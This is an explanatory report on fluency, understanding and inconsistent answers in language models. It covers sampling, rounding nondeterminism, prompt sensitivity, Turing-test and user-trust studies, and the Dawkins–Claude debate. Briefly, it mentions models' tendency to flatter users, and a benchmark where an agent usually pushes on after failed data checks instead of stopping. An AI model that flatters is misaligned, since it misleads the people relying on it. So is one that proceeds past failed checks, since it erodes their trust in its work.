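# Fluent language models, inconsistent answers, and whether the errors show a lack of understanding

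## What do fluency, understanding and a new session mean?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models and write fluently about almost any subject. But the same model can answer a question well in one conversation and badly in the next, and people disagree about what such errors show. Some conclude that the model never understood the question, while others think it mostly understands but occasionally makes mistakes.

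In an invented example, a traveller tells a model that the last ferry leaves at 17:30 on weekdays and 16:30 on Saturdays, that today is Saturday, and that they will reach the harbour by car at 17:00. They ask whether there will still be a boat. The model replies that they will miss the last one by half an hour and suggests ringing the harbour about a water taxi. The traveller then pastes the same message into a new session, and the model replies that they have half an hour to spare, enough for a coffee on the quay. Both replies are courteous, well organised and grammatical, but the second is wrong because it applies the weekday timetable to a Saturday.

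### How a model produces text, and what a session is

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the book's example, after the phrase "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, say "all", adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the longer phrase, where "the" has a probability of 0.77. It repeats these steps until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature affects how random each choice is, and this randomness is one of several reasons why two replies to the same question can differ.

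Jurafsky and Martin explain that a model can answer questions by predicting words because its training text contains many questions followed by answers, which makes an answer a likely continuation of a question. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", the word "Charles" is probable, and after "Charles", "Darwin" is. Developers first train the model to predict words in enormous collections of text. They then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, on pairs of responses in which one is preferable, and on problems with several steps and a clear right answer, such as mathematics. A model that has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers is called a reasoning model.

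Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers inside its network. The largest models have trillions of them. A user's question changes the context, which is all the text the model has available when it answers, but leaves the parameters unchanged. The context includes the user's message, the conversation so far and usually a system prompt, a set of instructions that, as Jurafsky and Martin put it, the provider's software "silently" places before the user's text. For example, when someone asks only for the capital of France, the model may also receive a paragraph of instructions to be helpful, knowledgeable and concise.

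A chatbot seems to remember a long conversation because the surrounding software sends the model a transcript of it with each new prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt *p*, returns an answer *a* and keeps nothing. The chatbot can therefore follow up its own last remark only if the software includes that remark in the next prompt. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, calls the interface "stateless" and tells them to send the whole conversation with every request. (A trial feature stores the conversation between requests, but it lapses after five idle minutes.) According to the guide, developers can also write the earlier replies themselves, so the transcript may contain replies that Claude did not produce.

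A session is one conversation, or one separate call to the model, and it normally starts without the text of earlier ones. An instance is the model together with the context of a particular session. The two ferry replies came from one model and two instances, and nothing from the first conversation could reach the second. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that if a chatbot writes that it has learned a lot from a conversation, any change in its behaviour stays inside that conversation, unless the developer later uses the transcript for training, which takes weeks or months.

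The exception is a memory feature, such as the one in ChatGPT, which can bring information from past chats into a new one, though not every detail. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, even a "temporary" chat can use existing memories unless the user turns personalisation off before the conversation begins. If someone tests a model by repeating a question in a new chat with memory on, the context can therefore differ even when the wording is identical.

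### Fluency

In this report, fluency means grammatical, well-organised and apt wording, whether or not the content is true or logical. Both ferry replies are fluent, though one would strand the traveller. Fluency is close to what linguists and cognitive scientists call formal linguistic competence. In *The debate over understanding in AI’s large language models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) contrast this with functional competence, the ability to understand and use language robustly in the real world. They judged that language models at the time had formal competence but still lacked the conceptual understanding that functional competence requires. Models have improved a good deal since, and van Duijn and colleagues, writing in late 2026, gave a milder assessment. They see near-human mastery of form, alongside an understanding in use that is "real but uneven" and still depends on the statistics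 of the training text.

### Three senses of "understanding"

Much of the dispute about understanding comes from people using the word to mean different things. Three meanings recur, and the evidence about inconsistent answers bears on each differently.

One use of "understanding" refers to an ability. Philosophers commonly distinguish understanding a subject, which requires grasping how its parts connect, from knowing an isolated fact, such as that it is raining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Several of the philosophers it covers, including Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt, hold that people who grasp such connections can do things that others cannot, such as applying the knowledge to new cases and drawing new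 inferences. Alison Hills speaks of "cognitive control". Someone might accept on another person's word that A is so because of B, with only a dim sense of how they are related, while a person who understands can reason from the relation. De Regt adds that the *feeling* of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, so we can test what a model can do without settling what it feels. In the ferry case, understanding as ability would include explaining why the traveller misses the boat and working out that the traveller would catch it if it ran an hour late.

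Others look for understanding in the inner organisation that produces the answers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the same idea of grasping connections but search for the connections inside the network. They distinguish three levels:

- *Conceptual understanding*: the model has a "feature", a particular direction in its internal activity, that responds to one thing under its many descriptions.
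- *State-of-the-world understanding*: the model links features into facts, and keeps track as the facts change.
- *Principled understanding*: a compact mechanism replaces a mass of memorised cases with the rule that connects them.

Their best-known example is at the conceptual level. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. A feature that merely accompanied talk of the bridge would not have changed the answer. Beckmann and Queloz caution that such mechanisms coexist with much cruder ones, including memorised fragments of text and heuristics (rules of thumb that often give the right answer but ignore part of the problem). A model may use the better mechanism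 for one task and a shortcut for the next. If Beckmann and Queloz are right, asking whether a model understands is too coarse without specifying what it is supposed to understand.

In the remaining use, understanding depends on experience of the world, or at least on contact with it. Van Duijn and colleagues trace this view to John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room argument. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese, alone in a room, receiving questions in Chinese characters and using a manual to work out which characters to send back. The replies are fluent, but the person understands none of them. Stevan Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Bender and Koller applied the argument to language models in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders, learns the patterns in their messages, and begins to impersonate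 one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander asks for help against a bear, it can't give useful advice because it has never had access to the things the words stand for.

Recent writers have restated the point. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), a model picks up patterns in how people describe the world, not patterns in the world itself. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) allows that models can "understand" language abstractly, but asks whether any has felt the relief of drinking water when thirsty.

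Van Duijn and colleagues report two replies to this view. First, many human concepts, such as *prime number* and *quark*, do not come from perception either, and their meaning may lie largely in their relations to other concepts, which text can teach. Second, people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy or to long-dead mathematicians because they belong to a community that uses those names, and a model trained on that community's writing might inherit the reference. The premise of the octopus story has also weakened, because current models take in images and sound. A model that acts as an agent can also delete a file and then fail to open it, which is a kind of contact with what "delete" means, although the feedback mostly arrives as more text. None of this gives a model the experience of thirst, so it will not satisfy a critic who thinks understanding requires felt experience and not only contact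 with the world.

How much the wrong ferry reply shows depends on which of these three uses is meant. It is direct evidence about ability, since the model failed to apply the timetable correctly and draw the right inference, at least on that occasion. It is only indirect evidence about inner organisation. A shortcut and a sound mechanism can give the same right answer, and a wrong answer does not reveal which of them was at work, so researchers have to look inside the model. The reply has almost no bearing on experience, because a model could answer every later ferry question correctly without ever having been near a ferry, and people who have spent their lives around ferries still misread timetables. Inner organisation can also occur without experience. Models trained on text alone have never seen a colour, yet van Duijn and colleagues report from a 2021 study that such models arrange colour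 words in a pattern that matches the geometry of human colour perception.

The same ambiguity affects surveys of opinion. Mitchell and Krakauer report that in a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in the field, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49 per cent disagreed. A respondent who took understanding to mean an ability and another who took it to mean an experience could have answered differently without disagreeing about any fact.

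### Three kinds of consistency

"Consistency" also has no commonly agreed definition, according to *Consistency in Language Models*, a survey of work from 2019 to 2025 by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025). Some researchers define it to suit their own study, others leave it undefined, and the definitions sometimes contradict each other. For example, Novikova and colleagues use "self-consistency" in one passage for whether similar questions receive similar explanations, and in another for agreement between a model's reasoning and its final answer. Van Duijn and colleagues use it for a technique for getting better answers, in which the software samples several lines of reasoning and takes the majority answer. A figure for "consistency" means little unless one knows which of these it measures.

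Three narrower terms will do most of the work from here on.

*Repeat consistency* is giving the same answer when the identical question comes up again in a new session. The ferry model fails this test.

*Rewording consistency* is giving the same answer to questions that differ in wording but not in meaning. With the same timetable, the traveller might ask, "If I get to the harbour at five on Saturday, have I missed the last boat?" A model that answered the original question by saying there would be no boat should say yes to this one. Novikova and colleagues call this property semantic consistency and write it as f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same thing.

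*Logical consistency* means giving answers that can all be true together. A model that agrees both that the traveller will catch the last ferry and that the traveller will not catch it breaks the simplest rule: if a statement is true, its negation is false. A model that accepts that X implies Y and that Y implies Z should also accept that X implies Z. Where order makes no difference, as in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, swapping the sentences should not change the verdict, so f(x, y) = f(y, x). Novikova and colleagues follow earlier work in listing semantic consistency alongside these rules. Keeping it separate is useful because a model can give the same answer when a question is reworded and still accept two claims that contradict each other.

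All three differ from accuracy. If the ferry model had answered in a hundred sessions out of a hundred, under every wording, that there would be a boat, and had said each time that the boat would not be gone, it would have been perfectly consistent and the traveller would still have been stranded. Novikova and colleagues likewise note that a model may be internally consistent and factually wrong. When two answers to a factual question contradict each other, at least one is false, so a user can detect an error without knowing the truth. Agreement between answers, however, doesn't show that they are true. For some requests, varied answers are fine, since a person who asks twice for a birthday poem probably wants two poems.

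### From fluent to understanding, from inconsistent to not

A reader of the water-taxi reply is likely to infer from the model's fluent, relevant writing that it understands. Mitchell and Krakauer report that people who credit models with understanding rely partly on such impressions and partly on scores in standard tests. A reader of the coffee reply may conclude that the model does not understand, since it contradicts itself over a simple matter. Mitchell and Krakauer write that, until recently, researchers generally agreed that AI systems did not understand their data as people do. They took the systems' brittleness, meaning unpredictable errors and poor performance on unfamiliar cases, as a key sign of this lack of understanding.

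People who infer understanding from fluency assume, usually without saying so, that only something that understands could write so well. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a counterexample, recalled by Beckmann and Queloz, in which a machine passes for intelligent by looking up its replies in a gigantic memorised table. Such a machine could be fluent, and if the table were fixed, it would also be perfectly consistent. People who infer a lack of understanding from inconsistency assume, again usually without saying so, that anything that understands a subject won't make this kind of mistake about it. But a ferry passenger who knows the Saturday timetable can still turn up at the wrong time.

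## Why does fluent text make people think the writer understands?

When a person speaks fluently about a subject, listeners can usually infer that the person understands it. Someone who can talk for half an hour about diesel engines and answer questions along the way has almost certainly spent time learning about them, because there is hardly any other way to know what to say. An actor can recite a mechanic's lines, and a bluffer can sound informed at a dinner party, but a few follow-up questions normally expose them. Examiners make the same inference when they judge a student's understanding by an essay.

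People also make this inference without noticing. After a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had a sense of self, an article in The Conversation explained that listeners automatically build a mental model of whoever is talking and fill it in with goals, feelings and beliefs. This saves effort in ordinary conversation, but it can lead listeners to credit a speaker with too much understanding or too little. Listeners often rate people with a foreign accent as less intelligent, and similar prejudices affect deaf people who sign and people who stutter.

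A language model learns to write by predicting text, and many of the people who wrote that text had learned their subjects. They used the right terms, explained things in the usual order, and added the caveats an expert would add. In learning to predict their sentences, the model learns to reproduce these features. It may also learn some of the subject, since knowing how engines work would help it predict what mechanics write about them. But this isn't guaranteed, and readers can't tell from the wording alone how much of the subject it has learned.

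The article gives an example from GPT-3, a model released in 2020. When asked to continue a sentence about peanut butter and pineapples, GPT-3 wrote that they are a great combination because their sweet and savoury flavours complement each other. A person who wrote that would probably have tried it. When asked why peanut butter and feathers taste great together, GPT-3 answered just as smoothly that both have a nutty flavour and that the peanut butter helps to offset the feather's texture. The example is weak evidence about what GPT-3 had learned about feathers, because the question invites nonsense and a person might play along, but it does show that the prose can stay equally good when the content stops making sense.

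### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, describe the common fallacy that anyone good at language must also be good at thinking. To avoid it, they distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence covers both general rules and idiosyncratic patterns. For example, English speakers write "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", with "are", even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before the verb. They also accept "a beautiful five days in New York" but reject "a days".

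Functional competence, the use of language in the real world, draws on abilities that aren't specific to language. Mahowald and colleagues discuss four: formal reasoning, world knowledge, tracking a situation as it unfolds, and social reasoning. The ferry reply that recommended a coffee on the quay failed only in functional competence.

The distinction comes from research on the human brain. Brain scans show that a network of language areas responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or work out what someone else is thinking. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can sometimes still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. These patients show that some thought can survive without language, but they don't directly show that a model could be fluent without understanding.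 The scans are more relevant because they suggest that the brain uses different machinery to build sentences and to reason. But models may not be divided in the same way, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) treats the extent of any such separation inside them as an open question.

In a 2024 revision of their paper, Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. For example, models could use the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly and still have trouble inferring from it that if the syntax improves, the semantics does too. That assessment predates today's reasoning models, but the distinction between the two kinds of competence doesn't depend on it. Mahowald and colleagues also warn against the opposite fallacy, that a system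 which reasons badly must be a poor model of language. They accept that a model can learn some knowledge and reasoning from text, because people convey a great deal of both through language. Fluency alone therefore doesn't show whether a model understands.

### ELIZA and the Turing test

People attributed minds to programs long before programs could write well. In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a chatbot that followed hand-written rules. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA had not learned from text and had no knowledge of any subject, yet users credited it with human qualities. Researchers now call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

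In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their conversation. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human. If interrogators can't reliably tell which is which, the machine passes. Turing argued that they would then have no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine. The usual objection is that people are poor judges, as the ELIZA effect suggests.

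In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a Turing test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then chose which one was human. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang and left out full stops, and 36 per cent of the time without that character. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was picked 56 per cent of the time with the character and 38 per cent without it. ELIZA, included to check that interrogators were paying attention, was picked 23 per cent of the time, about as often as the much more capable GPT-4o, which played without the character and was picked 21 per cent of the time.

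A witness could pass this test while showing little understanding. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often justified their verdicts by linguistic style, and they tended to be right when they judged a witness human because it didn't know something. GPT-4.5 had instructions not to pretend to have expansive knowledge of the world. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because they thought an AI would never be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, and intelligence only indirectly.

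Later results depend on the model and the rules. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish version of the test. The researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder, but after 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 judges remained undecided, which is no better than chance. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the model for a human. They call claims that models have passed "premature". But they tested GPT-4, from 2023, so the older model may explain the result as much as the stricter rules do.

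### What makes readers trust an answer

Most people who use a chatbot know it is one and want to know whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers can judge this from the text. Across their experiments, 301 people each read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Most lacked the expertise to check the answers themselves.

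The researchers measured how often readers were more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. On this measure, known as AUC, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers, which readers couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

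In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were more confident when an explanation began "I am sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They were also more confident in long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, than in short ones, and least confident in a bare statement of about nine words. But the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones: they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. In ordinary replies, the confidence of the wording mostly didn't match the model's internal probability. When Steyvers and colleagues selected cases in which it did, readers' judgements improved.

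In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The participants were in five groups of 25. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. Those who saw only the answers accepted 57 per cent of them and judged 54 per cent correctly. Those who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 66 per cent and judged 58 per cent correctly.

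The paper calls such explanations "persuasive but not informative", which is somewhat stronger than its figures support. They imply that the explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers from about 53 to 58 per cent, and of right answers by more, from 61 to 75 per cent. With groups this small, some of the difference may be chance. Another group, who read arguments for and against each answer, accepted no more answers than people who saw no explanation, and judged 60 per cent correctly. People who read the model's full written reasoning also judged 60 per cent correctly, but accepted more answers overall.

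More recent studies also find that how good an answer looks is only weakly linked to whether it is right. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, a small gap when individual ratings typically varied by almost a point. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. Reading its explanation of an earlier answer raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

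A chatbot's manner and people's familiarity with it also affect how competent it seems. Participants in *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) rated chatbots with a rational style 0.36 points more competent, and pessimistic ones 0.37 points less. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people used a chatbot over repeated sessions. Their ratings of its competence rose slightly, while their ratings of how appropriate its responses were stayed flat.

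### From one good answer to the next

A reader who decides that a model understands something also forms expectations about what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people update these expectations. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the new estimate could be badly wrong. In one case, a model correctly answered which position Claire was playing after several swaps in a football team. People then expected it to answer an almost identical question about Alice correctly, but it got that one wrong.

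Such expectations affect how useful a model is, because people choose what to ask it. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance as the sum, over all questions *x*, of h(x|f) · t(x, f(x)). Here t is 1 if model *f* answers *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of use that goes to *x*. A better model answers more questions correctly, but people may also ask it more of the questions it gets wrong. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Someone who sees the second model solve multivariable problems will naturally trust it with single-variable ones, and may get more wrong answers than a cautious user of the first model.

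When Vafa and colleagues gave successes and errors equal weight, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models they compared. When they assumed a user who would rely on a model only if at least 99 per cent sure it would answer correctly, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a far smaller model. The gap is narrow, the models are old, and the calculation used a statistical model of people's beliefs instead of live users. The result still suggests how improving a model could make its remaining errors harder to anticipate.

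These expectations are more accurate for people than for language models. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which participants could predict a person's performance on one task from their performance on another, but predicted a language model's poorly. They also assumed that whatever is hard for people is hard for a model. People even carry expectations from one subject to an unrelated one. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), each 10-point increase in belief in an AI after one task raised expectations for the next by 3 to 4 points.

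*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) confirmed that people use an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors. The researchers also expected mistakes on easy tasks to reduce use more than mistakes on hard ones, but they found no significant difference overall. In an exploratory analysis, task difficulty mattered mainly to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Those who follow the subject may have learned to expect a model to fail at easy tasks.

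### Richard Dawkins and Claude

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins gave an unusually candid account of being persuaded by a chatbot in *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry* (2026), an essay published by UnHerd on 30 April. It draws on nearly two days of conversation with Anthropic's Claude, which he named Claudia. (Exactly which Claude he was addressing is a puzzle for a later section.)

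Dawkins starts from his own version of Turing's test, in which you can consider a machine conscious if you question it at length and still think it is human. He says the more searching the questions, the stronger your conviction should be. Turing's first sample question was a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge. Claude wrote one in seconds, then others in Scots, Gaelic and the manner of several poets. Dawkins also gave it the text of a novel he was writing, and found its understanding so subtle that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" He asks anyone who disagrees "what more could it possibly take to convince you".

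Dawkins then argues from evolution. Consciousness presumably helped animals to survive, so conscious beings should be able to do something that unconscious ones can't. But Claude seems to him at least as competent as any evolved organism. If it isn't conscious, a "competent zombie" is possible, and biologists need to explain why evolution didn't produce zombies. Dawkins suggests that consciousness may be a useless by-product, that pain may have to hurt so that animals can't ignore it, or that there may be a conscious and an unconscious route to the same abilities. This part of the argument doesn't require Claude to be conscious. The blogger gideons, in *What is consciousness for*, points out that Dawkins never quite declared that it was, although his outburst about the novel comes close to saying so.

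In *Richard Dawkins and The Claude Delusion*, the psychologist Gary Marcus replies to Dawkins that Claude's output is mimicry and does not report any inner state. He has seen a model write about how its children are doing, which it did because people write such things. Two systems can produce similar words by very different means, so nobody can infer a shared inner life without looking at the mechanism. Marcus adds that Dawkins, unlike Turing, confuses intelligence with consciousness, and that a chess computer may be intelligent without being conscious. In his view, Dawkins's argument rests only on incredulity, an error Dawkins once mocked in a bishop who argued for God's existence.

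Part of this criticism doesn't apply, because Dawkins didn't simply take Claude's word. When asked what it was like to be Claude, Claude replied that it didn't know whether it had an inner life. Ingram reports in *Has Richard Dawkins lost his mind or has AI gained one?* that ChatGPT had argued in an earlier interview that it was not conscious, and that Dawkins seemed convinced it was. He relied mainly on the quality of the conversation and set aside what the models wrote about themselves. The objection about mechanism still applies, since the conversation is also model output.

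In *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, Häggström partly defends Dawkins' essay. He agrees that Turing's test was about intelligence. But Turing also observed that nobody can be certain that another person thinks, so we rely on a "polite convention" that everyone does. Dawkins extends this convention to Claude. The standard reply is that other people have brains like ours and Claude does not. Häggström answers that this assumes we know which similarities matter, though each of us has only one confirmed case of consciousness to judge from. He also criticises Marcus for being certain that Claude lacks consciousness merely because it matches patterns, since a system made of simple parts can have properties that the parts lack.

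Häggström's argument makes certainty about AI consciousness hard to defend on either side, but it doesn't make conversation good evidence. *Two replies to Dawkins on AI consciousness*, a set of teaching slides, summarises the neuroscientist Anil Seth's reason for doubting that it is. Doctors reasonably treat a brain-injured patient's articulate speech as a sign of consciousness, because in living brains the mechanisms that produce speech are closely tied to those associated with consciousness. Seth sees no such tie in a model that learned to predict human text. A model trained on many human descriptions of inner life could be expected to write movingly about its own whether or not it had one. If so, Claude's eloquence should barely change anyone's estimate of whether it is conscious.

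Dawkins also drew a more modest conclusion, that Claude understood his novel. If understanding is an ability, this could be true even if Claude has no experiences. Mimicry is a much weaker objection to this conclusion, because nobody had written about the unfinished novel, so Claude could not have copied a reading of it. A model that can correctly explain a new character's motives has at least part of the ability, even if it does so by imitating good readers. A long conversation about unfamiliar material is therefore relevant evidence of understanding.

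The evidence is limited, though, because the essay gives no examples of what Claude wrote about the book, and an author may be easily impressed by an attentive reader. Dawkins knew that models tend to flatter. In a follow-up, *When Claudia met Claudius* (2026), he describes asking one new Claude whether Donald Trump was the worst president in American history and another whether he was the best. Both listed opinions on each side and declined to choose. This is a sensible check for flattery, but it covers one question in two conversations and doesn't test whether a model understands a novel.

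The follow-up also records mistakes. Claudia and a second Claude, Claudius, repeatedly wished Dawkins good night in the morning. That may reflect missing information more than poor understanding, since a model has no access to the time unless the software supplies it, as Jones and Bergen's did before each message in their Turing test. Another mistake is harder to excuse. When Dawkins's right hearing aid stopped working, Claudius took him through a series of tests without success, and a specialist then fixed it almost at once by replacing the wax guard. Claudius afterwards wrote an elegant paragraph on why the simplest explanation should be ruled out first. Still, diagnosing a device through typed messages is difficult, and a person might have failed too.

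## Why can a model answer differently in a new session?

A model can give opposite answers to the same question, as it did to the ferry traveller, for several unrelated reasons. Some are relevant to whether the model understands timetables, while others involve only the computers and software around it.

### Sampling

At each step the network gives every possible next token a score, and a formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

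P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token *i*, T is the temperature, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The sum runs over all the tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a reply about a ferry has reached the words "You will" and the next word can only be "miss", which is right and has a score of 2, or "catch", which has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "miss" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 per cent, and "catch" gets the other 27. At 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles both scores and the gap between them, so the split becomes 88 to 12. At 2, it is 62 to 38. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "miss" approaches 100 per cent, so at a setting of zero the software takes the token with the highest score.

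When the chance of the right answer is 73 per cent, one of two new sessions will draw "miss" and the other "catch" about 39 per cent of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). Ten sessions will all be right only about 4 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, two sessions disagree 21 per cent of the time, and ten are all right 28 per cent of the time. Real questions differ in how close the scores of the possible answers are. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) found that small models, asked the same multiple-choice questions ten times, typically answered between 50 and 85 per cent of them consistently.

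Lowering the temperature makes replies more alike, but not necessarily more accurate. If "catch" had the higher score, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut the chance of the right reply from 27 to 12 per cent, and at zero every traveller would get the wrong reply.

A single draw can change the rest of the answer because the chosen token becomes part of the context for later tokens. After "You will catch", the likely continuations are ones that fit, such as half an hour to spare and a coffee on the quay. One unlucky draw can therefore lead to a whole paragraph of coherent but wrong advice.

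Users often can't turn the temperature down. In *CAR-bench*, a test of in-car assistants, Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026) set it to zero where they could, but the providers of Claude and GPT-5 fixed it at 1 when these models reasoned before answering.

Engineers choose to include the element of chance, which is useful for writing birthday poems, but the probabilities come from the model itself. A model that gives a 27 per cent probability to an answer the timetable rules out has a weaker grasp of the problem than one that gives it 0.1 per cent. If enough travellers ask, both models will give someone the wrong answer. A single wrong answer is much more likely to come from the first model, but it could have come from either.

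### Rounding on a busy server

A model often gives different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, where it should be deterministic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. A model computes its scores using an enormous number of such additions.

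The variation comes from other users' requests. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic may add numbers in a different order when the batch is larger or smaller. How busy the server is can affect the rounding in one user's scores, although no text passes from one user to another. Engineers commonly blamed processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He argues that this isn't what happens when a language model runs, and points out that a graphics processor can repeat the same large multiplication on the same data and get exactly the same result every time.

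Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. Horace He gave Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, in giving Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. With arithmetic programs that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. These programs are slower, though. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

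Differences in rounding are purely an engineering issue. If they change the answer, this shows at most that the model gave two continuations almost the same probability.

### Different text in the context

Sampling and rounding can make a model's replies differ even when the context is identical. Outside a laboratory, the context is seldom identical, because people reword their questions, ask them after different conversations, and use products with different hidden instructions.

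*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports how rewording tasks affected 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, using tools to do things such as search the web or change a flight booking. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. The researchers also made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. Most models handled the failures and new formats well, but many did worse when only the wording changed. The newest models showed modest improvements.

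Sensitivity to wording bears directly on understanding, because someone who understands that "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" ask for the same thing should treat them alike. Rabanser and colleagues measure this sensitivity by dividing a model's accuracy on paraphrased prompts by its accuracy on the originals and capping the result at 1. The cap slightly exaggerates the problem, since a chance drop in accuracy on the paraphrases lowers the score, but a chance rise above the original accuracy doesn't increase it.

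Instructions can have a larger effect than wording. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that analyse data from simulated industrial projects. When a check shows that the data can't support the next analysis, the agent should stop or change course. On 32 paired tasks, with three attempts at each, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision after 21 per cent of failed checks. This rose to 70 per cent when the researchers added a paragraph to the instructions explaining that a project that ends at a failed check counts as complete. But after checks that passed, where the agent should carry on, right decisions fell from 81 to 70 per cent. The same paragraph left another model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, at 19 per cent after failed checks.

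Two companies that give GPT-6 Astra different instructions could therefore form opposite opinions of its judgement. Their results wouldn't contradict each other, because the model received different requests. The 21 per cent figure is more troubling, because a competent analyst shouldn't need permission to stop. The extra paragraph made GPT-6 Astra wrong less often but also less consistent. Its three attempts reached different verdicts on 12 per cent of tasks, up from 4 per cent.

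### Updates and routing

Developers regularly replace the model behind a product. The new model has different parameters, so a person who asks a question in March and again in June may be comparing two models under one name. The provider can also rewrite the system prompt without changing the model.

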